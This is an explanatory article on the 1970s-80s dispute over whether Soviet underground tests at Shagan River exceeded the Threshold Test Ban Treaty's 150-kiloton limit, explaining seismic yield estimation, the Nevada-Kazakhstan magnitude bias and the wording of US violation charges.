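# The dispute over Soviet compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit

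## The 150-kiloton limit and how a yield is estimated from far away

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, barred both from underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Through most of the 1980s the US government said that a number of Soviet tests had "likely" broken that limit. Its evidence came largely from seismometers thousands of kilometres from the disputed tests, which took place at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. American analysts had to convert the seismometer readings into explosive energy, and many seismologists objected that the conversion made Soviet explosions look larger than they were.

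The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons. A kiloton originally meant the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, but this was imprecise because measurements of TNT range from about 900 to 1,100 calories per gram and there is more than one kind of ton. The scientists of the Manhattan Project therefore defined the kiloton as 10^12 calories, a convention the Soviet Union also used. Yield is still not precisely defined, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Only the "prompt" energy counts towards the yield, but there is no generally accepted definition of prompt, and neutrons from the device release further energy in the surrounding ground. The United States and the Soviet Union may therefore have counted slightly differently. For scale, the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of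 about 13 kilotons.

### How the limit came to be 150 kilotons

A 1963 treaty had already banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Attempts at a complete ban had stalled because the United States wanted some on-site inspection to supplement seismic data collected from a distance, while the Soviet Union considered it unnecessary. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), a US government fact sheet, gives this impasse as the reason the two governments agreed in spring 1974 to seek a partial limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev also wanted a threshold treaty to show for their Moscow summit that summer, because the strategic arms agreement they had hoped to sign there would not be ready.

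American officials at first considered limiting seismic magnitude, the size of an explosion as seismometers register it, rather than yield. *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, a memorandum from Lodal and Sonnefeldt to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, described a magnitude limit as the "standard" form of threshold ban. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) likewise proposed a threshold of magnitude 5.8, together with an annual quota of five tests. The advantage of a magnitude limit is that distant stations measure magnitude. Its weakness is that the same magnitude can correspond to different yields at different test sites, so the side with more absorbent rock could set off bigger explosions under the same limit. A yield limit is equal for both sides in the quantity that matters to weapon designers, but it meant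 that each side had to convert the other's magnitudes into kilotons before it could judge compliance.

The proposed limit rose as the summit approached. According to van der Vink and Paine, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US government's arms control office, recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 on arriving in Moscow. Kissinger raised the offer to 150 before the Soviet side had answered, after learning overnight that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger would accept nothing lower. The surviving papers fit this sequence. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger passed on Nixon's order for a programme to complete all essential testing above a 100-kiloton threshold by January 1976. The *Memorandum of Conversation* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian records Kissinger telling both leaders at the summit that the American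 side had proposed 150 kilotons and only a single threshold.

Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor any of the three levels, so verification probably did not decide the choice among them. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was most likely chosen because it restricted the American weapons programme least and removed a possible Soviet advantage. The United States could not easily conduct very large tests, because high-yield explosions in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas and using the alternative site, Amchitka Island in Alaska, caused political and environmental problems. The Soviet Union could still easily conduct such tests on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where American officials thought it had tested underground at up to about 3,000 kilotons.

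### The delay to 1976 and the unratified treaty

Article I obliges each party to prohibit, prevent and not carry out any underground weapon test with a yield exceeding 150 kilotons "beginning March 31, 1976". The delay of almost two years gave negotiators time to address peaceful nuclear explosions, which both countries had tried for engineering work and which Article III left to a separate agreement. A nuclear device for digging a canal is essentially the same as a weapon, so a limit on weapon tests alone would have let either country test larger weapons under the label of peaceful explosions.

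The Soviets wanted excavation explosions larger than 150 kilotons. An American memorandum on the follow-up talks, the Office of the Historian's *Threshold Test Ban/PNE Negotiations*, calls this claimed interest the main stumbling block remaining from the summit. In another *Memorandum of Conversation* from the 1974 meetings, Kissinger says that the United States could not in practice ratify the threshold treaty without some assurance on peaceful explosions, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko replies that the treaty would not come into force without an agreement on them. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty followed on 28 May 1976. It set the same 150-kiloton limit for any single explosion and allowed a total of 1,500 kilotons for a group fired together.

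In the meantime both sides were free to test large warheads. Van der Vink and Paine report that the American prototypes had yields of about two to seven times the coming limit. The director of Lawrence Livermore, one of the US weapons laboratories, testified in 1987 that the last high-yield tests had supplied the data to certify the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles and the B83 bomb. He added that American planners normally assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. Few people in 1976 worried about how exactly one could measure a Soviet test, partly because each side supposed that the other already had the high-yield data it needed for its next generation of weapons.

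President Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in July 1976, but the Senate did not consent until September 1990, and the treaties entered into force that December. Throughout the dispute, the 150-kiloton limit was part of an unratified treaty, but it still bound both states on two grounds. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each government separately announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit pending ratification. In addition, Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state that has signed a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless the state has made clear that it will not become a party. Neither government had indicated that it would not ratify. The United States could therefore allege a likely violation of "legal obligations" under a treaty that was not in force.

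### What the protocol promised, and when

Article II left verification to "national technical means", meaning each side's own monitoring equipment, and forbade interference with the other side's. It also required the parties to consult and to answer inquiries. Each side would rely mainly on seismometers outside the other's territory, and the drafters knew that estimating yields this way required information from the country being monitored. A protocol of the same date provided for the exchange of that information.

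Each party was to declare the boundaries of its test sites and of every "geophysically distinct" testing area within them, and to test weapons nowhere else. For each area, it was to describe the rock, its density, porosity and water saturation, the speed of seismic waves through it, and the depth of the water table. After each test it was to provide the coordinates, so that the other side could identify the rock in which the explosion took place. It was also to disclose the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two tests in each distinct area for calibration. Their yields had to be as close as possible to 150 kilotons and at least 15 kilotons. Past tests could be used, and neither side had to conduct a test solely for calibration.

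Calibration means using explosions of independently known yield to determine how magnitude relates to yield at a particular site. With data from two such explosions near the limit, an American analyst could have compared a new Soviet test directly with an earlier one at the same site. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields the other announced. Many experts doubted the value of the data for that reason.

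Designers cannot predict the yield of an experimental device exactly, so the two governments agreed in a separate understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could request consultations about them. The understanding mattered in practice to the United States because a device designed to yield 150 kilotons will sometimes yield slightly more. According to the Office of the Historian's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, the United States decided in 1976 to continue testing at design yields up to the full 150 kilotons and to draw no distinction between "design" and "actual" yield in interpreting the treaty.

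This allowance covers explosions that actually exceeded 150 kilotons, not errors in seismic estimates of yield. Neither the understanding nor the treaty specifies how one party should estimate the other's yields, or how far above 150 kilotons an estimate must be to count as evidence that a test exceeded the limit.

The protocol's second paragraph required the parties to exchange site boundaries, geology and calibration yields when they exchanged the instruments of ratification. They could look at one another's data shortly before then, but they did not have to exchange it any earlier. Without ratification, the exchange was delayed, and van der Vink and Paine date the eventual transfer to June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect. Some senators held back because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, but the data that would have improved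 the measurements was not due until after the Senate had approved ratification.

### From ground motion to magnitude

A nuclear device releases its energy in less than a microsecond, turning the surrounding rock into a bubble of gas at about a million degrees and several million atmospheres. A shock wave spreads outward, crushing the rock. The shock weakens with distance until the rock no longer breaks but only compresses and springs back, and from there it travels as a seismic wave. An array of seismometers in Norway detected a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. Tests near 150 kilotons were therefore easy to detect, and the dispute was only about their size.

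Three kinds of wave carry information about that size:

- **P waves** are waves of compression, like sound, that pass through the body of the Earth. They are the fastest and arrive first. Because they dive into the mantle, the hot rock beneath the crust, its condition affects how strong they are when they come up again.
- **Rayleigh waves** roll along the surface rather like ripples on a lake. At a period of 20 seconds and a speed of about 3 kilometres a second, one wave is some 60 kilometres long, so small irregularities in the rock disturb it little.
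- **Lg waves** travel in the continental crust, which traps them and guides them over long distances. They die out quickly under oceans, where the crust is thin.

A seismologist reduces each wave to a magnitude, a number on a logarithmic scale. For P waves this is the body-wave magnitude, mb:

mb = log(A/T) + B

Here A is the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds of the P wave, measured from peak to trough in nanometres and corrected for the instrument's magnification. T is the time in seconds that one cycle takes there, typically between 0.5 and 1.5. B is a correction for distance. Without it, the same explosion would appear smaller at a remote station than at a near one. The logarithm is to base 10, so for the same period, mb rises by 1 if the ground moves ten times as far and by 0.3 if it moves twice as far.

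The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, has the same form, log(A/T) + D, with the amplitude read from Rayleigh waves of about 20-second period and its own distance correction D. For Lg waves the analyst works backwards from the station, estimates what the amplitude would have been 10 kilometres from the explosion, and computes

mb(Lg) = 5.0 + log[A(10 km)/110]

In 1974, American estimates of Soviet yields used P waves alone. P waves are detectable at great distances even from small events, whereas Rayleigh waves from explosions below about 50 kilotons may be undetectable at long range, and Lg is similarly weak for small explosions. An explosion can also release natural stress in the surrounding rock (tectonic release), causing earthquake-like motion that distorts Ms, the magnitude measured from Rayleigh waves.

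No single station gives a reliable mb. The rock under a seismometer can amplify the waves, and deeper structures focus them on some places and scatter them away from others. The Office of Technology Assessment found that individual mb readings in the files of the International Seismological Centre, a data collection body in England, had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 units. Correcting for each station's consistent bias reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.15. If the remaining errors at different stations are independent, averaging over n stations divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, so 25 stations with a scatter of 0.15 each would give a mean with a standard deviation of 0.03. But the errors are not always independent. Focusing close to the explosion can raise or lower the signal over a whole continent, and twenty stations on that continent will then share the error. The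 network therefore needs stations at a range of distances and directions from the test site.

### From magnitude to yield

The second half of the job is empirical. Take explosions whose yields are known, plot their magnitudes against the logarithm of yield, and draw a line through the points. The American line came from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. For their own tests the Americans had yields from chemical analysis of the radioactive products, a method good to about 10 percent. The general form of the magnitude-yield curve is

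M = A + B log Y + bias correction

where M is any of the magnitudes and Y the yield in kilotons. (The letters are those of the sources, and A and B no longer mean what they meant in the formula for mb. They are now the height and the slope of the fitted line.) To estimate an unknown yield, one solves for Y. The bias correction allows for test sites whose rock passes seismic waves more or less efficiently than the rock under Nevada. Explosions in Kazakhstan sent out stronger P waves than equal explosions in Nevada, so without the correction their yields came out too high.

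The US government classified its values of A and B. There is, however, a published curve for Lg waves from explosions in water-saturated rock like that of the Nevada site, with a small extra term that bends the line:

mb(Lg) = 3.943 + 1.124 log Y − 0.0829 (log Y)²

The calculated seismic magnitude is 5.76 for a 75-kiloton explosion, 6.00 for 150 kilotons, and 6.22 for 300 kilotons. A fourfold range of yield thus spans less than half a unit of magnitude. Near the treaty limit, an error of a tenth of a unit changes the estimated yield by about 35 percent, enough to make a 150-kiloton explosion appear to be about 200 kilotons.

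Even at a single test site, explosions do not all fall on the line relating seismic magnitude to yield. They differ in depth and surrounding rock, which affects coupling, the share of their energy that goes into seismic waves. At a foreign site, the analyst faces the same scatter and also does not know the line.

### Random error, systematic error and the "factor of two"

Random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next, while systematic error shifts every measurement in the same direction, like a thermometer whose zero is in the wrong place. In a seismic yield estimate, the scatter among stations is mostly random. An error in the bias correction is systematic because the analyst applies the same correction to every test at the site. An error that seems random often turns out to be systematic once someone finds its cause.

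Seismologists state the total as a factor of uncertainty, the number by which one multiplies and divides an estimate to get the range that should contain the true yield 95 times in 100. They multiply and divide, where other fields add and subtract, because the errors are roughly symmetrical in magnitude and magnitude goes with the logarithm of yield. If σ is the standard deviation of the magnitude and B the slope of the curve, the factor is

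F = 10^(1.96 σ/B)

The uncertainty usually given for estimates of Soviet tests was a factor of two. For an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half between 118 and 190. A factor of 1.5 would narrow the 95 percent range to between 100 and 225 kilotons, and a factor of 1.3 to between 115 and 195.

In 1974 the "factor of two" uncertainty referred to 90 percent confidence, and only later to 95 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment and van der Vink and Paine both put the 1974 uncertainty at a factor of about 2.5 at 95 percent confidence, though the bell curve they assume gives a factor closer to 2.3. Either way, the Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted as adequate a less precise measurement than "factor of two" suggested ten years later.

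Random error can also make tests that comply with the limit look like violations. If a state tests repeatedly at 150 kilotons and the estimates have no systematic error, about half of them will come out above 150. For twenty such tests and a factor-of-two uncertainty, the Office of Technology Assessment calculated a 92 percent chance that at least one estimate would reach 225 kilotons or more.

Combining independent measurements reduces this kind of error. If Z independent methods each have a factor of uncertainty K, their combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z. Two methods with a factor of two each have a combined factor of 1.6, and three have a combined factor of 1.5. This was the argument for adding Rayleigh and Lg waves to the P waves on which the American estimates relied.

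The 92 percent figure is valid only if the whole factor of two is random error. At Shagan River, most of the uncertainty came from the bias correction, which nobody could check against a known yield, and analysts had widened the quoted random error to cover it. If that correction was wrong, the estimates for twenty tests would all be wrong in the same direction and by the same factor. Data from more stations and more tests would have made the average more precise but would not have removed this error. To remove it, the Americans needed an explosion at Shagan River whose yield they knew by some other means, and the protocol's two calibration tests would have provided that.

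## Why Soviet explosions looked larger than they were, 1965 to 1977

In 1965 the United States set off LONGSHOT, an underground nuclear explosion on Amchitka Island in Alaska, and announced a yield of 80 kilotons. Analysts estimated the yield from the P-wave magnitude measured at distant stations, using the formula they had derived from tests in Nevada. According to van der Vink and Paine, this estimate was 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. The Americans had built the device and knew its yield, so the discrepancy showed that the Nevada formula did not work in Alaska.

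It might not work in Kazakhstan either, where the Americans had no announced yield to check it against. Van der Vink and Paine date US recognition of this problem to the mid-1960s. But the government did not accept until 1977 that P-wave amplitudes vary with the test site, according to Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*. Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, had done much of the early research on the question, so he was describing an argument he had taken part in.

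### Hot rock under Nevada

A P wave bound for a distant station first travels down through the upper mantle beneath the test site. Under Nevada this rock is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs more of a passing wave's energy, a loss seismologists call attenuation. Eastern Kazakhstan, like Canada and the eastern United States, is old and geologically quiet. The mantle there is cooler, and P waves lose much less energy passing through it. An explosion in eastern Kazakhstan therefore gives a higher mb than an equal explosion in Nevada, a difference known as the magnitude bias.

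The usual formula for the loss is

A = A₀ e^(−π f t*)

where A₀ is the amplitude the wave would have had without absorption, f is its frequency in cycles per second, and t* (pronounced "t-star") is a time in seconds that expresses how absorbent the whole path is. To find t*, one divides the time the wave spends in each layer by the layer's quality factor, which is low for absorbent rock, and adds up the results. Seismologists measure mb from waves of about one cycle per second. Suppose that t* is 0.26 seconds greater for the path from Nevada than for the path from Kazakhstan. The Nevada wave then arrives with 44 percent of the amplitude of the Kazakh one, and its mb is lower by 0.35. At two cycles per second the same difference in t* would leave only about 20 percent. High frequencies die out first, so a hot path changes the character of the signal as well as its size.

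The mantle is cool beneath Novaya Zemlya and the American test sites at Amchitka and in Mississippi, but hot beneath the French test site in Algeria. The American magnitude-yield curve was based on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, and according to van der Vink and Paine, the mantle in both places weakens P waves. Although the data came from two countries on two continents, the French data could not have revealed the bias in the American data, because they probably had much the same bias.

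A second test on Amchitka, MILROW, helped to show how to correct for the site. Von Seggern and Lambert (1972) compared it with LONGSHOT, which was about a tenth as large, and found that magnitude grew with yield between the two at the same rate as in Nevada. Magnitudes in Alaska were thus higher than those in Nevada by a constant amount. If the same was true of Kazakhstan, one could correct for the site by subtracting a single number from every magnitude. The US government later did this, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the government chose the number to suit yields near 150 kilotons and that much larger or smaller explosions might need a different one.

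### P waves against surface waves

Seismologists could not repeat the LONGSHOT comparison in Kazakhstan without a known Soviet yield, but they could compare P waves with Rayleigh waves of 20-second period, which hot mantle hardly affects. These Rayleigh waves largely bypass the absorbent zone, and absorption is slight at their low frequency.

Evernden and John Filson made such a comparison in 1971. By Evernden and Marsh's account, they found that explosions in hard rock follow one relation between surface-wave magnitude and yield wherever they occur, as long as tectonic release does not disturb the Rayleigh waves. P-wave magnitudes did not follow a single relation. They did the work inside the Defense Department, which cleared it for open publication, so the government had access to it.

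In a 1972 paper on telling explosions from earthquakes, P. D. Marshall and P. W. Basham made a similar comparison, plotting mb against Ms for explosions in Eurasia and North America. The points fell into two groups, with the North American explosions having lower mb at the same Ms. The Office of Technology Assessment, which reproduced the plot, put the general offset between the Nevada and Soviet test sites at 0.3 to 0.4 units, or a factor of about two in P-wave amplitude. Such results led seismologists to suspect highly absorbent zones in the upper mantle.

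An offset between two magnitudes can come from either one. In *Causes of regional variation of magnitudes*, Ward and Toksöz (1971) used records from NORSAR, an array of seismometers in Norway, to compare earthquakes and explosions in the western United States with those in central Asia. Either the American events had unusually large surface waves, which would raise Ms, or they had unusually small P waves, which would lower mb. Ward and Toksöz put the anomaly at 0.6 to 0.8 units if it lay wholly in mb and 0.8 to 1.0 if it lay wholly in Ms, and said it might be a mixture. These figures are well above later estimates of the bias at Semipalatinsk. If part of the anomaly lay in the surface waves, the correction to mb should be smaller than the offset.

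Tectonic release was one reason surface waves could be misleading. An explosion that frees natural stress also sends out strong Love waves, surface waves that shake the ground from side to side, while an explosion in unstressed rock produces hardly any. Seismologists could therefore tell when an Ms value was suspect, but correcting it was harder. Evernden and Marsh thought that the corrected Ms for an explosion with a large release of stress might still be wrong by more than 0.1.

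The rock immediately around the device further complicated the comparison. *Seismic magnitudes of underground nuclear explosions*, a 1973 paper, divided explosions into two categories by the size of their P waves. It put Nevada explosions in granite in the same category as LONGSHOT, a French explosion in the Sahara and, by inference, the Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan and on Novaya Zemlya. If the mantle were the only influence, the Nevada explosions should have stood apart from the Alaskan and Soviet ones. Some of the apparent difference between test sites could therefore have come from differences in coupling between hard and softer rock. A correction was still needed, but this was a fair reason to want evidence about the mantle from sources other than explosions.

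### Evidence from the mantle itself

Many observations indicated that the mantle under Nevada strongly weakened the seismic waves passing through it. Geophysicists had measured unusually high heat flow in the western United States, and the electrical conductivity of the rock below also pointed to high temperatures. Shear waves, which move the ground at right angles to their direction of travel and are very sensitive to temperature, arrived weakened. One kind of shear wave that normally runs just beneath the crust was missing. Seismic waves had lost their high frequencies after crossing the mantle under Nevada, whether they travelled up from distant sources or down from local ones. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the same features occur together in many other parts of the world, and that most geophysicists recognise them as signs of strong attenuation.

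Most of these observations establish that a bias exists without giving its size. Evernden and Marsh went through the methods that do yield a number:

- **The speed of Pn**, the P wave that runs along the top of the mantle, is about 7.9 kilometres a second at the Nevada site and 8.2 to 8.3 at the Soviet sites. Hot rock is slower as well as more absorbent, and the contrast implies a bias of a few tenths of a unit. The method cannot fix the value for a particular site to within 0.1 or 0.2.
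- **P-wave travel times** are more precise. A wave that crosses hot mantle arrives late as well as weak, and the delay correlates closely with the loss of amplitude. For Semipalatinsk relative to Nevada, this method gave 0.45, with a stated error of 0.02.
- **Frequency content** gave about 0.35. The analyst assumes what mixture of frequencies the explosion produced, compares it with the mixture that arrived, and calculates the attenuation needed to turn the one into the other. Evernden and Marsh thought that the assumptions could put the result out by as much as 0.1.

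The travel-time method worked for Semipalatinsk because Soviet seismologists had for decades published the arrival times of P waves at a station there. Their bulletins did not give the amplitudes. With amplitudes from distant earthquakes, American seismologists could have measured the bias directly, since a wave weakens as much on its way up through the mantle as on its way down. Instead they had to infer the amplitudes from the times, and the stated error of 0.02 seems too small to cover any uncertainty in that inference. The method could not be used for the Arctic site because no station close enough to Novaya Zemlya had published arrival times.

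The values therefore ranged from about 0.35 to 0.45, a spread one would expect given the methods' weaknesses. Not all of them were available in 1977, because the studies that Evernden and Marsh cite for Pn speeds and frequency content date from 1979 and later. A reviewer in 1977 had LONGSHOT, the offsets between P waves and surface waves, the general evidence of a hot mantle, and the travel-time estimate that Evernden reported that year to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

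American weapon designers noticed something odd about the estimated Soviet yields before seismologists could explain it. A thermonuclear weapon has two stages. A smaller nuclear explosion, the primary, compresses and ignites the fuel of the secondary. Developing such weapons takes many tests of primaries, with yields that Evernden and Marsh put at no more than 10 to 20 kilotons. But applying the Nevada formula without correction to the first three years of regular Soviet underground testing, 1964 to 1966, gives no tests between 10 and 14 kilotons and puts the largest group at 80 to 112. For those estimates to be right, Soviet designers would have had to neglect primaries or build them at around 100 kilotons. Correcting for a bias above 0.35 lowers the yields, and the Soviet pattern then resembles the American one for 1963 to 1965. This argument assumes that Soviet designers worked much as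 American ones did, so it cannot establish the size of the bias precisely, but it makes a bias of zero very hard to believe.

### One magnitude, four yields

Suppose that distant stations give a Soviet test an mb of 6.2, about the highest value reached at Semipalatinsk under the treaty. For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh published the curve

log Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95

With no correction for bias, a magnitude of 6.2 gives a log Y of 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, or a yield of about 630 kilotons. Subtracting a bias of, for example, 0.35 before using the curve lowers the magnitude to 5.85, which is what the same explosion would have had in Nevada. Log Y is then 2.36 and the yield 230 kilotons.

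| Correction | Magnitude after correction | Yield by Evernden and Marsh's curve (kilotons) | Yield by a steeper line (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.20 | 631 | 382 |
| 0.20 | 6.00 | 355 | 251 |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 230 | 183 |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | 173 | 149 |

Every row has the same magnitude, but a reader who saw only the yields might think the first test was at four times the limit and the last was at about the limit or slightly over.

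The yield estimate also depends on the curve, as the final column shows. In Evernden and Marsh's formula, the amplitude of P waves grows as the 0.8 power of yield. *Seismic magnitudes of underground nuclear explosions* gives an exponent of 1.1 for yields from 6 kilotons to a megaton. The steeper line in the table uses that exponent and, purely for illustration, is set to cross Evernden and Marsh's line at 100 kilotons. With a correction of 0.35, the two lines give yields that differ by 47 kilotons, nearly a third of the treaty limit. With no correction, the difference is about 250 kilotons, because the magnitude is further from the crossing point.

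Even with the Nevada data, the curve relating magnitude to yield remained uncertain. Evernden and Marsh's line differed somewhat from one that Evernden had published with Charles Archambeau a year earlier. The new line included two explosions near 90 kilotons, Miniata and Starwort, which constrained the high-yield end. The slope changes at about 50 kilotons, so small explosions are a poor guide to large ones. The government's curve was secret, so an outsider who knew the government's correction still could not have reproduced its yield estimates.

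On Evernden and Marsh's curve, a 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada would have an mb of 5.70, so a Soviet test of mb 6.2 would comply only if the bias were at least 0.50. They favoured 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and accepted that this left the largest tests somewhat above the limit. They allowed that those tests might have exceeded 150 kilotons, but expected the explanation to be a slightly larger bias, the rock at the site or small errors in the curve. Each of these is hard to rule out, because a magnitude error of only 0.06 can raise a yield estimate from 150 to 178 kilotons.

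Evernden and Marsh calculated that the yields of all Soviet underground tests added up to 59 megatons without any correction and 19 megatons with the corrections they considered right.

### The first reports of violations and the 1977 correction

The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC) runs the seismometer network that the United States uses to monitor test ban treaties. According to van der Vink and Paine, AFTAC started reporting yields significantly above 150 kilotons for Soviet tests when the two governments began observing that limit in spring 1976. The published magnitudes help explain these reports. Evernden and Marsh give a maximum mb of 5.8 for the period immediately after the limit took effect. Their curve converts that magnitude to 200 kilotons without a correction and to 73 kilotons with a correction of 0.35.

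The Carter administration, which took office in January 1977, protested privately to the Soviet government, which firmly rejected the charge. That year, AFTAC's scientific review panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed a correction for bias, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. Evernden and Marsh put the recommended correction at 0.2 and say that the evidence presented at the time indicated at least 0.40.

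Evernden and Marsh call the figure a bureaucratic decree and say that the government never gave its reasons. Van der Vink and Paine say that the panel wanted a "conservative" value, one that made it relatively certain that the United States would not underestimate a Soviet explosion. If the true bias was 0.4 and the Americans subtracted 0.4, an explosion somewhat over the limit might pass as legal whenever the measurement happened to come out low. Subtracting only 0.2 made this much less likely.

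*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington that opposed the treaty, described the correction as a political device. It claimed that the government stopped releasing Soviet yields to the public, then looked for a scientific reason to doubt its own estimates. According to the paper, the Carter White House ordered the intelligence agencies in 1977 to adopt a method that halved the estimates, so tests that had looked like violations of around 300 kilotons became compliant.

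The two accounts roughly agree on the size of the change. On Evernden and Marsh's curve, subtracting 0.2 divides every yield by 1.8, close to the halving that the Heritage Foundation complained of. They disagree about whether the change was scientifically justified. The evidence for it long predated the Carter administration. LONGSHOT had shown the error in 1965, and Evernden and Filson had published their comparison in 1971, three years before the treaty. The White House may well have welcomed the correction, or even pressed for it, since it removed an awkward dispute with Moscow. But if politics had determined its size, an administration looking for Soviet compliance would probably have taken the full 0.4 that the data allowed.

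No one had calibrated the Soviet site, so the Heritage Foundation had a better point when it called any assumed bias "at best an educated guess". But assuming zero bias was also a guess, and the evidence ruled out zero more clearly than any other value.

The panel's caution in leaning towards high estimates made sense for warning an intelligence agency how large Soviet tests might be. Accusing a country of breaking a treaty requires the most likely yield and an honest range around it, and if anything the accuser should lean low. AFTAC's estimates now served both purposes, and because the safety margin was built into the correction itself, someone reading a yield in kilotons could not see it.

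The margin was also a large systematic error. On Evernden and Marsh's curve, a correction that is too small by 0.15 multiplies every yield by 10^(1.25 × 0.15), or 1.54. If the true bias was 0.35 and the analysts subtracted 0.2, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would on average have appeared as 231 kilotons, or as 308 if the true bias was 0.45. Even with the right correction, half the estimates of such a test would exceed the limit by chance. That share rises to about 89 percent when the correction is 0.15 too small, even if the whole factor of two is random scatter, and it is higher if the scatter is smaller.

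On average, a Soviet test would have appeared to exceed 150 kilotons once its actual yield passed about 97 kilotons, or about 73 if the bias was 0.45. Soviet weapon designers had no reason to keep yields that low, since the treaty allowed 150.

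## The US charge of "likely" violation, 1978 to 1988

For about two years after the limit took effect, the largest Soviet tests at Shagan River had a body-wave magnitude of about 5.8. The maximum then rose, eventually reaching about 6.2. On Evernden and Marsh's curve, with the correction of 0.2 that American analysts had adopted in 1977, these magnitudes correspond to yields of 112 and 355 kilotons. The correction had brought the earlier Soviet tests under the limit, but the largest later tests appeared to exceed it even with the correction.

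The Carter administration said little about this in public. In 1980 the Senate Armed Services Committee heard that the best estimate for a number of Soviet tests was "rather close to the 150-kiloton limit", but that the uncertainty was almost a factor of two either way, so they could be bigger or smaller "by quite a lot". The Heritage Foundation paper *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) contrasted this with a statement by Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that the tests had seemed to range as high as 400 kilotons by the criteria in effect when the two sides made the agreement. Those criteria included no correction for bias. Subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude to correct for it lowers 400 kilotons to about 225, which explains much of the gap between the two statements, although 225 is still 50 percent above the limit.

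A test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September 1980 caused particular alarm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* cites congressional sources who thought it had probably yielded around 700 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh's curve gives only 631 kilotons even for a magnitude of 6.2 with no correction, so whoever arrived at 700 had probably left the correction out.

The magazine also described satellite photographs showing that the Soviets had parked their measurement vans about twice as far away as usual, and that the explosion had cracked and sunk the ground considerably more than earlier tests at or below the limit. This evidence is more interesting than another seismic estimate because it does not depend on the properties of the mantle. But it still relied on a comparison with earlier tests whose yields the Americans knew only from seismology. If those tests had been at 75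 kilotons, a legal test at 150 would also have done more damage to the ground. The United States protested to Moscow without announcing it, and declined a suggestion from members of Congress that it stage a test of similar size.

The charge became public in 1982, when several senators urged President Reagan to seek ratification and the White House answered by disclosing its doubts about Soviet compliance. In July Eugene Rostow, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, spoke of "real concerns" about the number of Soviet tests. Reagan went further in March 1983, telling a news conference that there was "every reason to believe" there had been numerous violations.

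### The wording of the charge in 1984 and 1985

Congress then required the president to report on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements generally. In a newsletter for the Federation of American Scientists, John Pike and Jonathan Rich (1984) attributed the demand to Senate conservatives who wanted proof of Soviet deception and grounds for shelving arms control. Reagan sent the first report on 23 January 1984.

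The text, published by the Reagan Library (1984), covers seven issues with varying degrees of certainty. It states that the Soviet Union "is violating" the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, has "almost certainly" violated the treaty on missile defences by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and has "probably" violated parts of the SALT II agreement on long-range missiles. On nuclear testing, the covering letter states only that the Soviet Union "is likely to have violated" the yield limit.

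The finding was more cautious than Reagan had been ten months earlier, when he saw every reason to believe that there had been numerous violations. In it, the US government described the evidence as ambiguous, because of both the pattern of Soviet testing and uncertainties in verification, and said it had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion". It still held that the evidence indicated that Soviet testing "for a number of tests" amounted to "a likely violation of legal obligations".

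The public text gives no yields, identifies no test and does not attach a probability to "likely". It restates the understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but does not indicate how far the suspect tests were thought to exceed that allowance. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published two months later, reports that 15 tests since 1978 appeared on American instruments to be substantially above 150 kilotons.

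Later discussion tended to drop the report's hedges. The Congressional Record's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984) shows that nine days after Reagan sent the report, Senator James McClure of Idaho opened a speech on Soviet violations by recalling the naval treaties that Japan and Italy had broken in the 1930s.

The wording hardened within the government too. In February 1985 Reagan told Congress that the administration reaffirmed its earlier conclusion (Reagan Library, 1985). The finding behind his message is in the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive that the government later declassified. It states that ambiguities and uncertainties had "continued in 1984", but that evidence from that year "confirms" the January 1984 finding. The test ban finding omits the earlier admission that no definitive conclusion was possible.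 This was not part of a general change in wording, because the directive keeps that admission, almost word for word, in its judgement on the SS-16, a Soviet missile.

Another year of testing probably could not have confirmed anything, because analysts were still subtracting too small a number from every magnitude. They would again have overestimated the yields of any new Soviet tests near the limit. The same error had inflated the old estimates, so the new ones agreed with them.

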